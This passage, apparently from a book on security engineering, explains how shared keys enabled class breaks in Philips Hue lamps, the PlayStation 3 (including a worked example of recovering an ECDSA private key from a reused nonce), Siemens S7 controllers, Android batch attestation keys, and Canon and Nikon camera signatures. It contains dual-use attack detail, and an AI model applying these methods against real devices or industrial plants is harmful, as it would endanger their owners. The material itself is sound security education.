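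The researchers extracted the key through a side channel, the lamp's power consumption, rather than by breaking the cipher. Eisenbarth and colleagues had done much the same with KeeLoq chips. The researchers used readily available equipment that cost a few hundred dollars and never saw a genuine update. With the key, they wrote their own firmware and installed it on a lamp by radio. The official Hue app then displayed the software version as "IrradiateHue".

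The price of the equipment understates the fixed cost F, because the attack also took expertise. Itkin (2020), in *Don't be silly*, a study for the security company Check Point, found that the Hue bridge's firmware was encrypted. Even with Ronen advising him, he decided that repeating the key extraction would not be easy and looked for another way in. But only one team has to extract the key, and anyone who has it can then install software on lamp after lamp by radio.

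### From lamp to lamp

To install an update by radio, the attacker first has to move the lamp from its owner's network to his own. ZigBee lamps have a feature called Touchlink for joining a new network, with a proximity test meant to stop strangers from using it at a distance. Ronen and colleagues found a bug in the implementation that let them bypass the test. From a moving car, they made lamps at their own institute flicker from more than 70 metres away. They also flew a drone towards an office building in Beer Sheva, Israel, where they had installed several lamps. The lamps began to respond soon after take-off, when the drone was 350 metres away, and were flashing SOS in Morse code by the time it reached the building.

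Itkin explained that an ordinary Hue lamp could use the same bug to take over nearby lamps. An infection could therefore spread from lamp to lamp without using the internet or anyone's phone.

Such an infection dies out if the lamps are too far apart. Ronen and colleagues used percolation theory, which studies when randomly scattered points that connect only to near neighbours form one large network, to estimate how many lamps an infection needs to spread widely. For Paris, which covers about 105 square kilometres, they calculated about 15,000 lamps, or 143 per square kilometre, roughly one per football pitch. In the standard version of this model, the network forms when each point has an average of about 4.5 others within range. At the density calculated for Paris, this corresponds to a radio range of about 100 metres.

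Below the critical number of lamps, the infection dies out; above it, a single infected lamp could start a chain reaction across the city within minutes. The researchers thought Paris had almost certainly passed the threshold. Their estimate assumes that lamps are scattered at random, whereas real lamps cluster in certain homes and offices. Nobody has tested the spread across a whole city.

The researchers listed several kinds of harm, including jamming Wi-Fi and disturbing the electricity grid by switching all the lamps on and off together. Malicious firmware could also block all further updates, so Philips could reprogram a lamp only by taking it apart. Philips would also have to recall unsold lamps with the old firmware, because a nearby infected lamp could infect them as soon as somebody plugged them in.

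### What Philips fixed

Philips asked the researchers to delay their paper until it had fixed the problem, and released an update on 4 October 2016. According to The New York Times' *Why Light Bulbs May Be the Next Hacker Target*, the company assessed the impact as low because an attacker needed specialist hardware and unpublished software and had to be close to the lamps. In a statement reprinted in Donoff's *Philips Issues Response to Nov. 3rd New York Times Article* (2016), Philips added that nobody had created a virus. Ronen and colleagues, however, wrote that they had "developed and verified" an infection that jumps between lamps.

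Accounts also differ on how much the update fixed. Ronen and colleagues wrote on their project page that Philips had fixed the takeover bug, but LEDinside's *Philips Lighting Rebut Media Claims of Hue Bulbs Virus Infection* reports that Ronen told the news site Motherboard an attacker could still create malicious updates. In 2020, Itkin reported that Philips had only been able to stop ordinary lamps from taking over their neighbours, so an attacker with his own transmitter could still take over a lamp from up to 400 metres away and replace its firmware. Itkin used this as the first step of an attack that went through the bridge into the owner's home network.

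Stopping the chain reaction mattered because an attacker now has to bring a transmitter within range of every lamp he wants. This raised the per-device cost c but left the global key as useful as before.

Sending out a new key would not have solved this. The lamps accept only updates encrypted with the old key, so anyone who had that key could decrypt the update and read the new key. An attacker who missed the update could extract the new key from a lamp the same way as the old one. An update could perhaps have switched the lamps to verifying signatures, if their chips had enough room and Philips could replace the code that checks updates.

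### Four years of the PlayStation 3

The PlayStation 3, released in 2006, starts up through a *chain of trust*, in which each program checks the signature of the next one before running it. The chain runs from a loader that Sony installs at the factory to the hypervisor, which supervises the operating system, then to the kernel, the core of the operating system, and finally to the games.

On 29 December 2010, a group called fail0verflow explained at the Chaos Communication Congress how it had broken this chain. *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010), the slides from the talk, lists how long other devices had lasted: 11 days for the iPhone, a month for Nintendo's Wii and a year for the Xbox 360. The PlayStation 3 had lasted four years. The group attributed this to Sony's decision to let owners install Linux, which gave hobbyists little reason to attack the console. Sony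 left the feature out of a slimmer model in 2009, then removed it from older consoles after the American hacker George Hotz had used it to attack the hypervisor. By the group's count, the break came 12 months after Sony closed the console.

The group included segher, who later described how he and others had reconstructed the HDCP master key, and bushing, who had bought the graphics cards for that project. One slide mentions the "full reconstruction" of something with its name blanked out, which had made the news earlier that year. This was probably the master key, which would support the account that segher and Wanda gave 14 years later.

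In 2010, a USB device called PSJailbreak exploited a flaw in the PlayStation 3's operating system and let owners run copied games. Sony fixed the flaw with an update, but owners found a way to undo the update. The console has a service mode for repairs, which it entered after using a symmetric key to check a special USB plug. Hackers extracted the key and used a leaked service program to reinstall older firmware. So although the console's software was signed, its service mode relied on a symmetric key and had the same weakness as the lamps.

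Fail0verflow attacked the loaders, which decrypt and check the rest of the system. They run on a processor core isolated from the operating system. One loader mishandled Sony's revocation list, which names software that the console must refuse. When it copied the list into its protected memory, it took the list's length from the list itself. By supplying a false length, the hackers overwrote the loader's memory and obtained its AES decryption keys.

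These keys could decrypt Sony's programs but not sign new ones. To sign programs, the group needed Sony's private key, which was not stored in any console.

### One random number for many signatures

Sony signed its software with ECDSA, a standard signature method. To sign a program with the hash z, the signer chooses a secret random number k and calculates two numbers, r and s. The first comes from k alone, by a calculation on an elliptic curve that nobody knows how to reverse in practice. The second is

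s = k⁻¹(z + r·d) mod n,

where d is the private key and n is a large prime number that comes with the curve. The k⁻¹ means dividing by k in arithmetic that keeps only remainders after division by n. A console can check r and s with the public key, without knowing k or d.

An outsider who sees a signature has one equation with two unknowns, k and d. A second signature gives him another equation but also a new k, so he never has enough equations. If the signer uses the same k twice, he has two equations for two unknowns. He can easily spot the repetition, because r depends only on k and is the same in both signatures. Subtracting one equation from the other removes d, which gives

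k = (z₁ − z₂)/(s₁ − s₂) and then d = (s₁k − z₁)/r, both mod n.

Suppose, for example, that n = 101, the private key is d = 11, and the signer always uses k = 5. Let r = 9, although a real r would come from the curve. These numbers make the divisions come out evenly.

- For a program with hash 16, s₁ = (16 + 9×11)/5 = 23.
- For a program with hash 41, s₂ = (41 + 9×11)/5 = 28.
- The attacker sees the signatures (9, 23) and (9, 28). He calculates k = (16 − 41)/(23 − 28) = 5.
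- He then finds the private key, d = (23×5 − 16)/9 = 11.

He can now sign his own program. If its hash is 1, then s = (1 + 9×11)/5 = 20, and every console will accept (9, 20) as Sony's signature.

Real keys are far too large to guess, but the algebra is the same, and a computer solves it immediately. Sony appears to have had several signing keys. In a newsgroup thread started by Grieu (2011), a participant quoted a comment that each type of loader had its own key, and each key had its own constant in place of the random number k. In its slides, fail0verflow contrasted this with its own Wii software, which reads 30 new random bytes for every signature. Another remedy is to calculate k from the private key and the program's hash, so that different programs get different values even if the random number generator fails.

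Guarding the private key would not have helped Sony, because the signatures on its own software revealed it. Four days after the talk, Hotz published what SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011) called the console's root key, which let anyone sign code as Sony. Sony had sold more than 35 million consoles by then, according to the announcement of the talk by bushing and colleagues.

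### Why Sony could not repair the consoles already sold

A repair has two parts. Sony has to supply a corrected program, and the console has to refuse the old one, which still has a genuine signature. Fail0verflow listed which parts of the system allowed this under Sony's own specification:

| Part | Task | Sony can update it | Sony can revoke old versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| bootldr | begins the start-up | no | no |
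| metldr | runs the other loaders | no | no |
| lv1ldr and lv2ldr | decrypt the hypervisor and the kernel | yes | no |
| Hypervisor | supervises the operating system | yes | no |
| Kernel | core of the operating system | yes | yes |
| appldr | decrypts games | yes | yes |
| Games | | yes | yes |

The slides show the copying mistake in lv2ldr. Sony could write a corrected version, but a hacker could still load the old one, and the console would accept it. The group therefore concluded, before it turned to the signatures, that the chain of trust was broken for every console sold.

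With the calculated signing keys, hackers no longer needed an old program with a mistake in it, because they could write and sign their own loader. The part that runs the loaders, metldr, cannot be updated, so Sony could not make it require signatures from a new key. Sony could use new keys in the later parts of the chain, but an owner who controls an earlier part can change or skip the later checks. Sony could fully fix the problem only in consoles it had not yet built.

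Games were a separate problem because every disc in the shops was signed with the old keys, and a console cannot distinguish Sony's signature from one forged with the same key. If consoles had rejected the old keys, honest customers would have lost their games, just as they would have lost their DVD players if the studios had revoked the leaked player keys. To avoid this, Sony would have had to give the consoles a list of every genuine game signed before it changed keys.

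Nintendo had a similar problem with the Wii. Bushing and colleagues counted 73 million Wii consoles, 30 million of which had a vulnerable boot loader. Nintendo had released nine firmware updates in three years, but about a million people still used the group's unofficial software.

### Reports of leaked PlayStation 5 keys

Around the start of 2026, news sites reported that hackers had leaked the PlayStation 5's boot keys, which Sony builds into the processor and cannot change after manufacture. The reports remain unconfirmed. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* discussed the consequences only on the assumption that the keys were valid. Both it and Maruccia's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys may be out in the wild* relied on a blog called The CyberSec Guru.

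The two articles also describe the keys differently. Tom's Hardware wrote that hackers could use them to decrypt and study the console's boot loader, while Maruccia wrote that they verify its signature. Neither use would let anyone sign software, which takes Sony's private key. If the keys are genuine, hackers may be about where fail0verflow was after extracting the decryption keys but before solving the equations. In October 2026, *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked* (Campbell, 2026) reported a video of an apparent new break of the PlayStation 5. The break seemed to exploit a kernel flaw, which Sony may be able to fix with an update.

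### Losing the signing key

When a maker signs its firmware, the devices no longer have to store a secret key. They all trust signatures made with the maker's private key, however, so losing that key is also a class break. An attacker who steals it, or recovers it through a mistake in the signing software, can do as much damage as one who extracts a key shared by all the devices.

Computer makers have also lost such keys to theft. In 2023, a ransomware group called Money Message broke into MSI, a Taiwanese manufacturer, and took 1.5 terabytes of data, including private keys, according to slides by the security company Binarly (2025). Some of the keys were for Intel Boot Guard, a feature that lets a processor check the first firmware a computer runs. Binarly counted more than 100 MSI models affected by the Boot Guard keys and about 60 affected by keys that MSI used to sign firmware updates.

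The breach also exposed an Intel key that Binarly considered more powerful than the Boot Guard keys. Binarly found it on devices from HP, Lenovo and three other companies, so a theft from one manufacturer put its competitors' customers at risk. In March 2025, a researcher alerted Binarly to a possible leak of Boot Guard keys from Clevo, which builds laptops that other brands sell. The keys had apparently been left in a firmware update package.

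## Siemens industrial controllers and their shared private key

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged computer that runs a machine or part of a plant. It reads sensors such as thermometers and pressure gauges and, following its program, switches motors, valves and heaters on or off. An engineer writes the program on a PC and sends it to the controller over the plant's network, while operators monitor the process on separate control panels. *Nope, S7ill not Secure*, by Adir, Biham and colleagues, cites an estimate that Siemens had 31 per cent of the world PLC market in 2017.

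Anyone who can send a controller a new program can change what the machinery does. In *Rogue7*, Biham, Bitan and colleagues recall the best-known case, the Stuxnet malware of 2010, which reprogrammed Siemens controllers at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant so that the centrifuges damaged themselves while the operators saw normal readings. Less elaborate attacks in late July 2026 targeted control equipment at more than 30 water systems in Minnesota and briefly shut down the well and treatment plant in the city of Braham (Cheek, 2026, *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*).

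Siemens controllers have a password setting, called access protection, with four levels. At the first level, anyone on the network can read and change everything. At the second, they can read everything but not change the program. At the third, they can see only operating values and diagnostics. At the fourth, the controller does not communicate without the password.

### One private key for a product family

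Siemens introduced the S7-1200 in 2009 and the larger S7-1500 in 2012. In early 2013 it added public-key cryptography to both, along with version 12 of TIA Portal, the software that engineers use to program them. Biham and colleagues worked out how an S7-1500 and TIA Portal set up a connection:

1. The controller sends its model, its firmware version and a 20-byte random number.
2. TIA Portal looks up the public key for that model and version. It picks a random secret, encrypts it with the public key and sends it to the controller.
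3. The controller decrypts the secret with its private key. Both sides calculate a session key from the secret and the random number, and use it to add a check value to every further message.

TIA Portal contains only public keys, so an attacker gains little by taking the software apart. But every controller of the same model and firmware version had the same private key. A correct answer therefore proved only that TIA Portal had reached some controller of the right type. The controller did not check who was connecting to it.

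The same design protected stored data. The security company Claroty found that each model and firmware version had a "CPU key", which encrypted programs and settings. It also found a "family key" for the whole S7-1200 or S7-1500 range, which did the same when TIA Portal did not know the exact model.

Siemens later explained that in 2013 there was no practical way to manage and distribute individual keys in industrial plants, and that it could not justify the extra work for its customers and their system integrators. Customers' habits support this. Finck's *On the hype around the critical Siemens S7-1200/S7-1500 vulnerability CVE-2022-38465* describes four years of connecting factory machines to his company's data platform. About 90 per cent of the Siemens controllers he encountered had no password, and the rest used one short password for all machines from the same manufacturer. Few of these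 customers would have looked after a separate key for each controller.

If Siemens had installed a separate key in each controller at the factory, as in HDCP 2 televisions, customers would not have had to look after the keys. Stored settings are harder to protect this way. If TIA Portal encrypts them for one controller and that controller fails at night, the spare that a technician installs cannot read them, whereas any controller in the family can read settings encrypted with a family key.

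Siemens also knew that shared keys could leak. Its S7-1200 controllers with version 2 firmware came with a built-in certificate authority, which users could set their web browsers to trust. In 2012 a researcher obtained the authority's private key. According to a Siemens advisory, anyone with the key could forge a certificate for any website, and browsers that trusted the authority would accept it.

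### A public warning in 2019

Biham and colleagues presented a fake engineering station at the Black Hat security conference in August 2019. It could start and stop an S7-1500 and load a program of their choice. They could also leave the original source code in place, so an engineer who checked the controller would see the old program while a different one was running. None of this required the private key, because the controller accepted any station that knew the protocol. Finck had worked out the protocol alone in six weeks that same year.

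The researchers warned that extracting the private key from one controller would compromise every controller with the same firmware version. Avishai Wool, one of the team, said in Dark Reading's *Siemens S7 PLCs Share Same Crypto Key Pair, Researchers Find* (2019) that "if you crack one, you've cracked all of them." Siemens responded with a short notice, *BlackHat Talk "Rogue 7"* (2019), which advised customers to switch on access protection. That was reasonable advice against the fake station, which did not have the password, but the controllers still shared a private key.

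### Reading the key out of one controller

Claroty's research group, Team82, reported in October 2022 that it had extracted the private key. The group first searched an unencrypted firmware file for the S7-1200, but the file did not contain the key, so the group had to get it from a controller.

A controller runs its owner's program in a restricted area of memory and should block that program from the rest. In 2020 Team82 found a flaw in this separation, CVE-2020-15782. One instruction copied data without checking its source or destination, so a specially written program could alter an internal memory address and then read or write anywhere in memory. The researchers used the flaw to copy the entire firmware out of an S7-1500 and found in it the function that reads the private key. They made the controller run that function and put the key where they could read it, and later discovered that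 the whole product line shared the key.

Siemens could fix the memory flaw, but an attacker needs only one controller that still has it to extract the key, which also works on controllers whose owners have installed every fix except a new key system. In its notice, *Siemens SIMATIC S7-1200 and S7-1500 CPU Families*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave the problem a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 but described it as "not exploitable remotely". This is true of extracting the key, but an attacker who already has it can use it over a plant's network.

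### What the key opened

| Use of the key | What else the attacker needs | What he gets |
|---|---|---|
| Decrypting a stored project | The project file or the controller's memory card | Passwords, and keys for the controller's encrypted connections |
| Decrypting settings read from a controller | Network access, and protection at level 1 or 2 | The password hash |
| Decrypting recorded traffic | A point on the network that the settings pass through | The password hash |
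| Impersonating a controller | A position between the engineer's PC and the controller | A connection with the engineer's rights |

A controller stores only a hash of its password, so that someone who reads its memory does not learn the password. In this case, though, they could log in with the hash alone.

The attacker impersonates the controller so that the engineer's PC connects to him, then decrypts the secret the PC sends. He uses this secret to open his own connection to the real controller, which replies with a challenge that only someone with the password can answer. He forwards the challenge to the engineer's PC and sends its answer to the controller. The controller then gives him full rights, and he can change the program. This works even at the fourth protection level, so the measure Siemens had recommended in 2019 no longer protected against an attacker with the key and a position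 on the network.

In the cost model, F covers a controller and the expert work of extracting the key. The per-device cost c is the cost of getting into each plant's network, which can be high in a well-run plant and close to zero where the controller is directly on the internet.

### The repair

Siemens had already released a fix when Claroty published. TIA Portal version 17 and the matching firmware protect the stored settings with a password that the owner sets for each controller. Connections use TLS 1.3, the protocol that also secures websites, and each controller has its own private key and certificate. By default, TIA Portal creates each controller's certificate, records it and warns the engineer if the controller presents a different one. The owner can also have TIA Portal or an outside authority sign the certificates.

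Siemens' advisory *Weak Key Protection Vulnerability in SIMATIC S7-1200 and S7-1500 CPU Families* (2022) lists the first safe firmware versions as 4.5.0 for the S7-1200 and 2.9.2 for the S7-1500. Besides updating the firmware, the owner must convert the project to the new version, load it into the controller and set the controller to accept only secure connections. Otherwise, the old protocol may remain available.

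Siemens did not fix one product, the ET 200SP Open Controller CPU 1515SP PC, which is based on PC hardware, and did not plan to. It advised owners who could not update to use the old protocol only on trusted networks and to keep outsiders away from project files and memory cards. CIRCL's vulnerability record also lists two SINUMERIK controllers, which run machine tools, as affected below version 6.21. The advisory does not list even older controllers such as the S7-300, but they are no safer, because according to Finck they have no authentication system at all.

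### What it costs to change the keys

Finck listed the work for a single machine. Somebody has to buy a licence for TIA Portal 17, update the firmware of every controller, update the control panels and other equipment that communicates with them, convert the project, switch off the old protocol, create the certificates and load everything into the devices. Production stops during this work. Any panel still using the old protocol loses its connection when the controller starts refusing that protocol.

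The factory that owns a machine often cannot update its controller, because the machine builder kept the project file or would void the warranty if anyone changed it. The builder has no contract to supply security updates and little reason to touch a machine that works. Finck expected the owner to get an expensive quotation or no answer, and predicted that a mass update of the millions of affected controllers "simply isn't going to happen". He recommended separating the factory network from the office network, which requires neither the machine builder's help nor a halt in production.

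If the change costs $2,000 per machine in labour and lost output, the owners of 10,000 machines pay $20 million in total, and that total rises with every controller sold. At the illustrative prices used earlier, the attacker paid $200,000 for the key, regardless of how many controllers share it.

### How many owners updated

Nobody has published a count of how many plants made the full change. The nearest evidence comes from controllers visible on the internet. Modat's *Thousands of Siemens PLCs Are Listening. So Are Threat Actors* (2026) reports that a scan on 20 August 2026 found 7,435 Siemens S7 services there. Of these, 5,449 were identified as S7-1200s, and about 2,890 of those (53 per cent) ran firmware 4.5 or later.

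That is probably an upper limit on the share of these S7-1200s with the full repair, because a controller with new firmware may still accept the old protocol. It also doesn't mean that half the owners updated, since some of the controllers must have left the factory with the new firmware. Plants that leave a controller open to the internet are likely to be careless about other things too, so the figure may be higher elsewhere, but owners of controllers behind a firewall may feel less need to update them. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) found the same pattern in a wider search. Many of the 68,243 industrial devices it found, from many manufacturers, ran firmware with critical flaws that had been public for years. Rodda and Mavroudis suspected that owners hadn't updated because they feared downtime.

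In 2022 Siemens knew of no attacks that used the key but thought them increasingly likely. The day before Modat's scan, American agencies warned that attackers were using AI-written programs against S7 controllers at water, power and chemical plants. According to Modat, the programs relied on a freely available communication library, and the agencies named no particular vulnerability. Attackers may not need the key, because a controller without a password will accept commands from such a program whatever key it contains.

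### Individual keys that controllers give away

Adir and colleagues examined the new system on an S7-1500 and presented the results in 2024. They found that TIA Portal can request a controller's settings, which include its private key in encrypted form. The controller does not require a certificate from the requester. If the owner has not set a settings password, an attacker on the network can decrypt the key and impersonate the controller. Each controller now has a different key, but the same request works on all of them.

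TIA Portal encrypts control programs with keys that it still protects using a fixed key shared by several models. The researchers could prepare a malicious program on a controller in their laboratory and load it onto another.

The researchers concluded that the update could make a plant less secure, because impersonating a controller had been impossible under the old protocol. That was true only for attackers without the old private key, since Claroty had shown that the key made impersonation possible. Owners can prevent the attack by setting the password and installing the keys on a separate, protected network. But they may then need up to four kinds of password, different for each controller or user, which brings back the burden Siemens had wanted to spare them in 2013. The researchers preferred a central server that stores the credentials and decides who may connect to which controller.

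### Rockwell's key

Rockwell Automation, an American competitor, had a similar problem with its Logix controllers, which used a key to recognise Rockwell's programming software. Researchers at Claroty, Kaspersky and a South Korean university found that an attacker could get the key from the software, without opening a controller. Rockwell disclosed this in February 2021 and said in its notice, *Authentication Bypass Vulnerability Found in Logix Controllers* (2021), that no patch can fix it.

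Rockwell's remedy is CIP Security, an extension of the industrial network protocol that uses certificates or keys managed by the customer. Some newer controllers support it directly, and others need an additional module or a separate device. For many older models, Rockwell could only recommend turning the controller's switch to "Run", which can block changes to the program. SecurityWeek's *Rockwell Vulnerability Allowing Remote ICS Hacking Exploited in Attacks* reported that in March 2026, five years after the disclosure, CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.

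## Phones and cameras that sign statements about themselves

Android phones shared signing keys for privacy, whereas Siemens had shared keys to save its customers work. If each phone proved its condition with its own key, apps could use that key to identify the phone. Google therefore had manufacturers install the same signing key in large batches of phones. Whenever someone leaked a batch key, Google had to either accept forged statements or reject the uncompromised phones in the batch. It now issues short-lived certificates to each phone online instead. Camera makers also wanted their devices to sign statements about where photographs came from. Canon and Nikon both had signing keys extracted from their cameras, and in 2025 Nikon had to withdraw a newer system even though nobody had extracted a key from it.

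### How a phone attests

A bank may want to know whether a customer's phone runs an altered operating system that could steal passwords. Its app cannot simply ask the operating system, because an altered one can give any answer. Android phones therefore produce the answer in secure hardware, either an isolated part of the main processor or a separate chip. Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* and Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation* describe the process:

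1. The bank's server sends the app a random number, called the challenge.
2. The app asks the phone for a new key pair. The secure hardware creates one and keeps the private key.
3. The secure hardware puts the new public key, the challenge and a description of the phone into a certificate, and signs it with the phone's *attestation key*.
4. The phone adds a chain of further certificates. One of them vouches for the attestation key, and the last is Google's root certificate.
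5. The app sends the whole chain to the bank's server. The server checks that the chain ends in Google's root, that each certificate vouches for the next, and that Google has not revoked any of them.
6. The server compares the challenge and the description with what it expects.

The challenge prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer. The check has to run on the server, because an altered phone could fake the result.

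The phone's signed statement includes the date of the last security patch and whether the owner has unlocked the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. It also includes one of four boot states. "Verified" means the phone checked its software against the manufacturer's key, and "self-signed" means it used a key the owner had installed. "Unverified" means the bootloader is unlocked, and "failed" means the software did not pass the check.

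A careless server can still accept a false description. An attacker can get a genuine certificate for an ordinary key from his phone's secure hardware, use that key to sign another certificate containing an invented description, and add that certificate to the end of the chain. Every signature in the longer chain is valid. Google therefore tells developers to trust only the description closest to the root, because the secure hardware did not write any that come after it.

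Phones that were released before Android 7.0 may have no such hardware. Android then imitates attestation in software and signs the certificate with a key that anyone can read in Android's public source code. These certificates prove nothing, and the server can recognise them because they do not lead back to Google's root.

### Why phones shared their keys

Barnes and Willden, of Google's Android security team, write in *Trust but verify attestation with revocation* (2019) that manufacturers had to install a batch key supplied by Google from Android 8.0 onward. A phone sends the certificate for its attestation key with every attestation. If each phone had its own permanent key, any two apps could compare certificates and discover they were on the same phone. The owner could not remove this identifier, even by erasing the phone. Android keeps serial numbers away from ordinary apps for the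 same reason.

Google set out the rule in Android's compatibility definition, the requirements that manufacturers must meet. The Android 9 version, in the Android Open Source Project's *Keys and Credentials*, requires enough devices to share a signing key that it can't be used as a device identifier. It describes sharing a key among 100,000 phones as "one way of meeting this requirement", so the figure was not a fixed minimum. Under this example, a manufacturer that made a million phones of one variant could use ten keys, and one that made 30,000 would put the same key in all of them.

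The figure no longer appears in the Android 17 definition. The Android Open Source Project now requires only that manufacturers prevent the signing keys from serving as permanent identifiers. This wording allows phones to have separate keys if they replace them regularly.

### What a leaked batch key does

Anyone who has a batch key outside its phone can sign any description, and so can present a phone with an altered operating system, or a program on a PC, as a locked phone with verified software. Barnes and Willden list accidental disclosure, mishandling and extraction by an attacker among the reasons Google might have to revoke a key. Factories had to handle the private keys to install them, so a key could also leak before the phone was sold. According to Android Developers, Google finds leaked keys by analysing the attestations that phones send, by finding the keys on social media and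 other public sites, and through reports from researchers.

Batch keys do little to stop this attacker, because he needs only one working key. He can even use a key from one manufacturer's phone to attest for any other device, since he writes the device description himself.

Giving each batch of phones its own key limits the damage when Google revokes one. If a billion phones shared one key, Google would have to reject all of them, but with batches of 100,000 it would reject only 0.01 per cent.

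AACS needed broadcast encryption because disc players are rarely online, but a bank's server can look up keys in a list of those no longer valid. Google publishes such a list at a fixed web address, and it protects only the services that check it. Each entry gives a status, either "revoked" (permanent) or "suspended" (temporary), and usually a reason, such as a compromised key or a software flaw. Barnes and Willden explained that each certificate used to give the address of a revocation list, but Google replaced that arrangement, which it found too inflexible.

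Revocation also affects phones whose owners have done nothing wrong. A server cannot distinguish a forged attestation from a genuine one that another phone in the batch signed with the same key, so it has to reject both. An app may then fail to work on a phone that is intact and has up-to-date software. In the post *Upgrading Android Attestation*, Google engineer Bires (2022) warned that the harm to such owners was growing as more services came to rely on attestation, which was already used for digital car keys and identity documents.

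Google usually revokes a leaked key within several days, according to Android Developers. It tends to wait if the affected phones can first get new keys securely, and it considers how many phones a revocation would affect. An attacker might therefore be able to use a key from a popular phone for longer than one from a rare phone.

### Certificates issued online

Bires described a replacement called *remote key provisioning*, which gives each phone its own keys without making it easy to track:

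1. In the factory, the phone's secure hardware generates a permanent key pair. The manufacturer reads out only the public key and sends it to Google.
2. When the owner first connects the phone to the internet, the phone generates a set of new attestation keys. It asks Google to certify them and signs the request with its permanent private key.
3. Google checks the signature against the public key from the factory and returns certificates for the new keys.
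4. The phone uses a different attestation key for each app. It repeats the process when the certificates expire, generally after two months at most, or when it runs out of keys.

Two apps can no longer tell that they are on the same phone by comparing certificates, because they never see the same one. Google split the work between its servers so that the one that identifies the phone does not see the attestation keys. Bires concluded that Google could not trace an attestation to a particular phone, but the owner has to trust Google to keep the servers separate.

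The factory no longer handles any secret, so nobody there can leak one. Android Developers states that key leaks affect only the older method. That seems right for keys that a manufacturer mishandles, but an attacker might still extract a key from their own phone. The Android Open Source Project rates the isolated area of the processor as only "moderately resistant" to direct hardware attack, and the separate chip as highly resistant.

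Such an attacker would gain less than from a batch key. An attestation key from one phone expires within about two months. If he extracts the phone's permanent private key, he can request new certificates until Google notices, but Google can then exclude that phone without affecting others. Each certificate chain also shows roughly how many certificates Google has issued to the phone in the last 30 days. If a thousand people used one phone's identity, that number would probably be far above average. To serve many users without attracting attention, the attacker would have to break into many phones, so the per-device cost c matters again.

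If attackers find a flaw in a phone model's secure software, Google can also refuse to issue certificates to phones that still run the compromised version. A phone that installs the fix can get certificates again, whereas a phone with a revoked factory key could fail the check permanently.

### The new root and the older phones

Google introduced remote provisioning as an option in Android 12, but its pages differ on when it became mandatory. In 2022 Bires announced that Android 13 would require it. The Android Open Source Project lists it as mandatory from Android 15, while Android Developers describes support in Android 15 as optional. Android Developers adds that phones that launch with Android 16 can use only remote provisioning.

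In 2026 Google also changed the root certificate, on which every chain depends. The new root started signing certificates on 1 February, and phones with remote provisioning were due to use it exclusively by 10 April. It uses ECDSA, the signature method that Sony misused on the PlayStation 3, and Google plans to add a key that should resist quantum computers. Google told developers to trust both roots, and Bayton, a website about managing Android devices, warned that services that recognised only the old one would reject most modern phones after April.

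Older phones with factory keys cannot switch to the new root. A service that wants to keep their owners as customers must still accept the old one, and a leaked batch key will work there until Google revokes it. Since the changeover, a service can tell from the root which method a phone uses, so it could ask for extra proof from phones under the old root, though this would somewhat inconvenience honest owners. It cannot exclude every forger who uses a batch key without also excluding the honest owners of older phones.

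### Canon's key for each camera model

Camera makers tried to build devices that could sign statements about themselves years before Android did. Some Canon cameras could add *Original Decision Data* to a photograph, check values that would reveal any later change to the image, its date or its location. The Associated Press used the system, and courts could rely on it to check photographic evidence, according to Computerworld.

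*Canon Original Data Security System Compromised* (ElcomSoft, November 2010) announced that the Russian security company had extracted the signing key from a Canon camera. ElcomSoft's analyst Sklyarov explained the method in more detail the following spring in *Forging Canon Original Decision Data* (2011). The EOS 30D added 160 bytes to the end of each image file, including a 20-byte check value for each of four parts of the file and another for the whole. Sklyarov noticed that 20 bytes was too short for a public-key signature but was the length of a common symmetric check value. He then copied the camera's firmware, found the calculation in it and recovered the key.

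Every camera of a model had the same 256-bit key. Before using it, the camera replaced the last 32 bits with its own body number, which made the key appear unique to that camera. But the camera also wrote this number into every photograph, where a forger with the model's key could read it. KeeLoq remotes had the same weakness, because each one broadcast its serial number.

From 2007, Canon used a third version of the system in which every camera had a separate secret, and Sklyarov did not know how to calculate one camera's secret from another's. Each photograph includes a key number and a circuit-board number, which identify the key the verifier should use. A forger who has extracted one camera's secret can write that camera's two numbers into any image, calculate the check values with the secret, and add the body number of the camera he wants to blame. Canon's verification system evidently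 did not check whether the board and the body belonged together, so despite the separate secrets there was still a class break, in which one camera's secret was enough to forge photographs that appeared to come from any other.

Canon's verification kit, which cost about $700, accepted ElcomSoft's faked pictures as original, including one of an astronaut planting a Soviet flag on the moon. According to Computerworld, Sklyarov had extracted keys from ten models.

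Sklyarov thought Canon could do nothing for cameras already sold. In future models, it could put the calculation in a separate chip that never reveals the key, and prevent the camera from running other people's programs, which might otherwise use that chip to sign their own images. He reported the problem to Canon in September 2010. IPA, a Japanese government agency that certifies security products, had approved the system for the EOS-1D Mark III in August 2007 and revoked the certification in July 2011.

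### Nikon's key, 2011

In April 2011, ElcomSoft's *Nikon Image Authentication System* reported that ElcomSoft had also extracted the signing key from a Nikon camera. ElcomSoft published forged images that passed Nikon's verification software. According to Photography Blog's *ElcomSoft Discovers Vulnerability in Nikon's Image Authentication System*, ElcomSoft believed that all nine Nikon models with image authentication were vulnerable, including the D200, D300 and D3.

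Nikon had used a matched pair of keys, but it stored the private key in the camera and did not protect it well enough. In *Nikon Image Authentication System Cracked*, Schneier (2011) recalled co-writing a paper fifteen years earlier that proposed a *hash chain* to limit the damage if someone obtained a camera's key. In the chain, each record includes a hash of the one before it. A thief who later gets the key can sign new photographs, but he cannot insert one into an older series without changing all the records that follow. Those changes can be detected only if somebody has kept a copy of a later record for comparison.

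### A genuine signature on a false photograph

By the 2020s, camera makers were moving to a common standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Under this standard, the camera signs the image and a record of its origin with a private key, and attaches a certificate that anyone can check. Nikon added this to the Z6III with firmware version 2.00 on 27 August 2025. It called the service its first of this kind and aimed it mainly at news organisations. Owners got their certificates through Nikon Imaging Cloud, the company's online service.

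About a week later, Adam Horshack, a photographer who contributes to the website Nikon Rumors, found that he could make the camera sign an image it had not taken. Nikon Rumors published his report in *Major vulnerability in Nikon's C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025). The camera's multiple-exposure function blends several shots into one picture, and the photographer can choose an existing file on the memory card as the first shot. The camera then signed the result as its own photograph.

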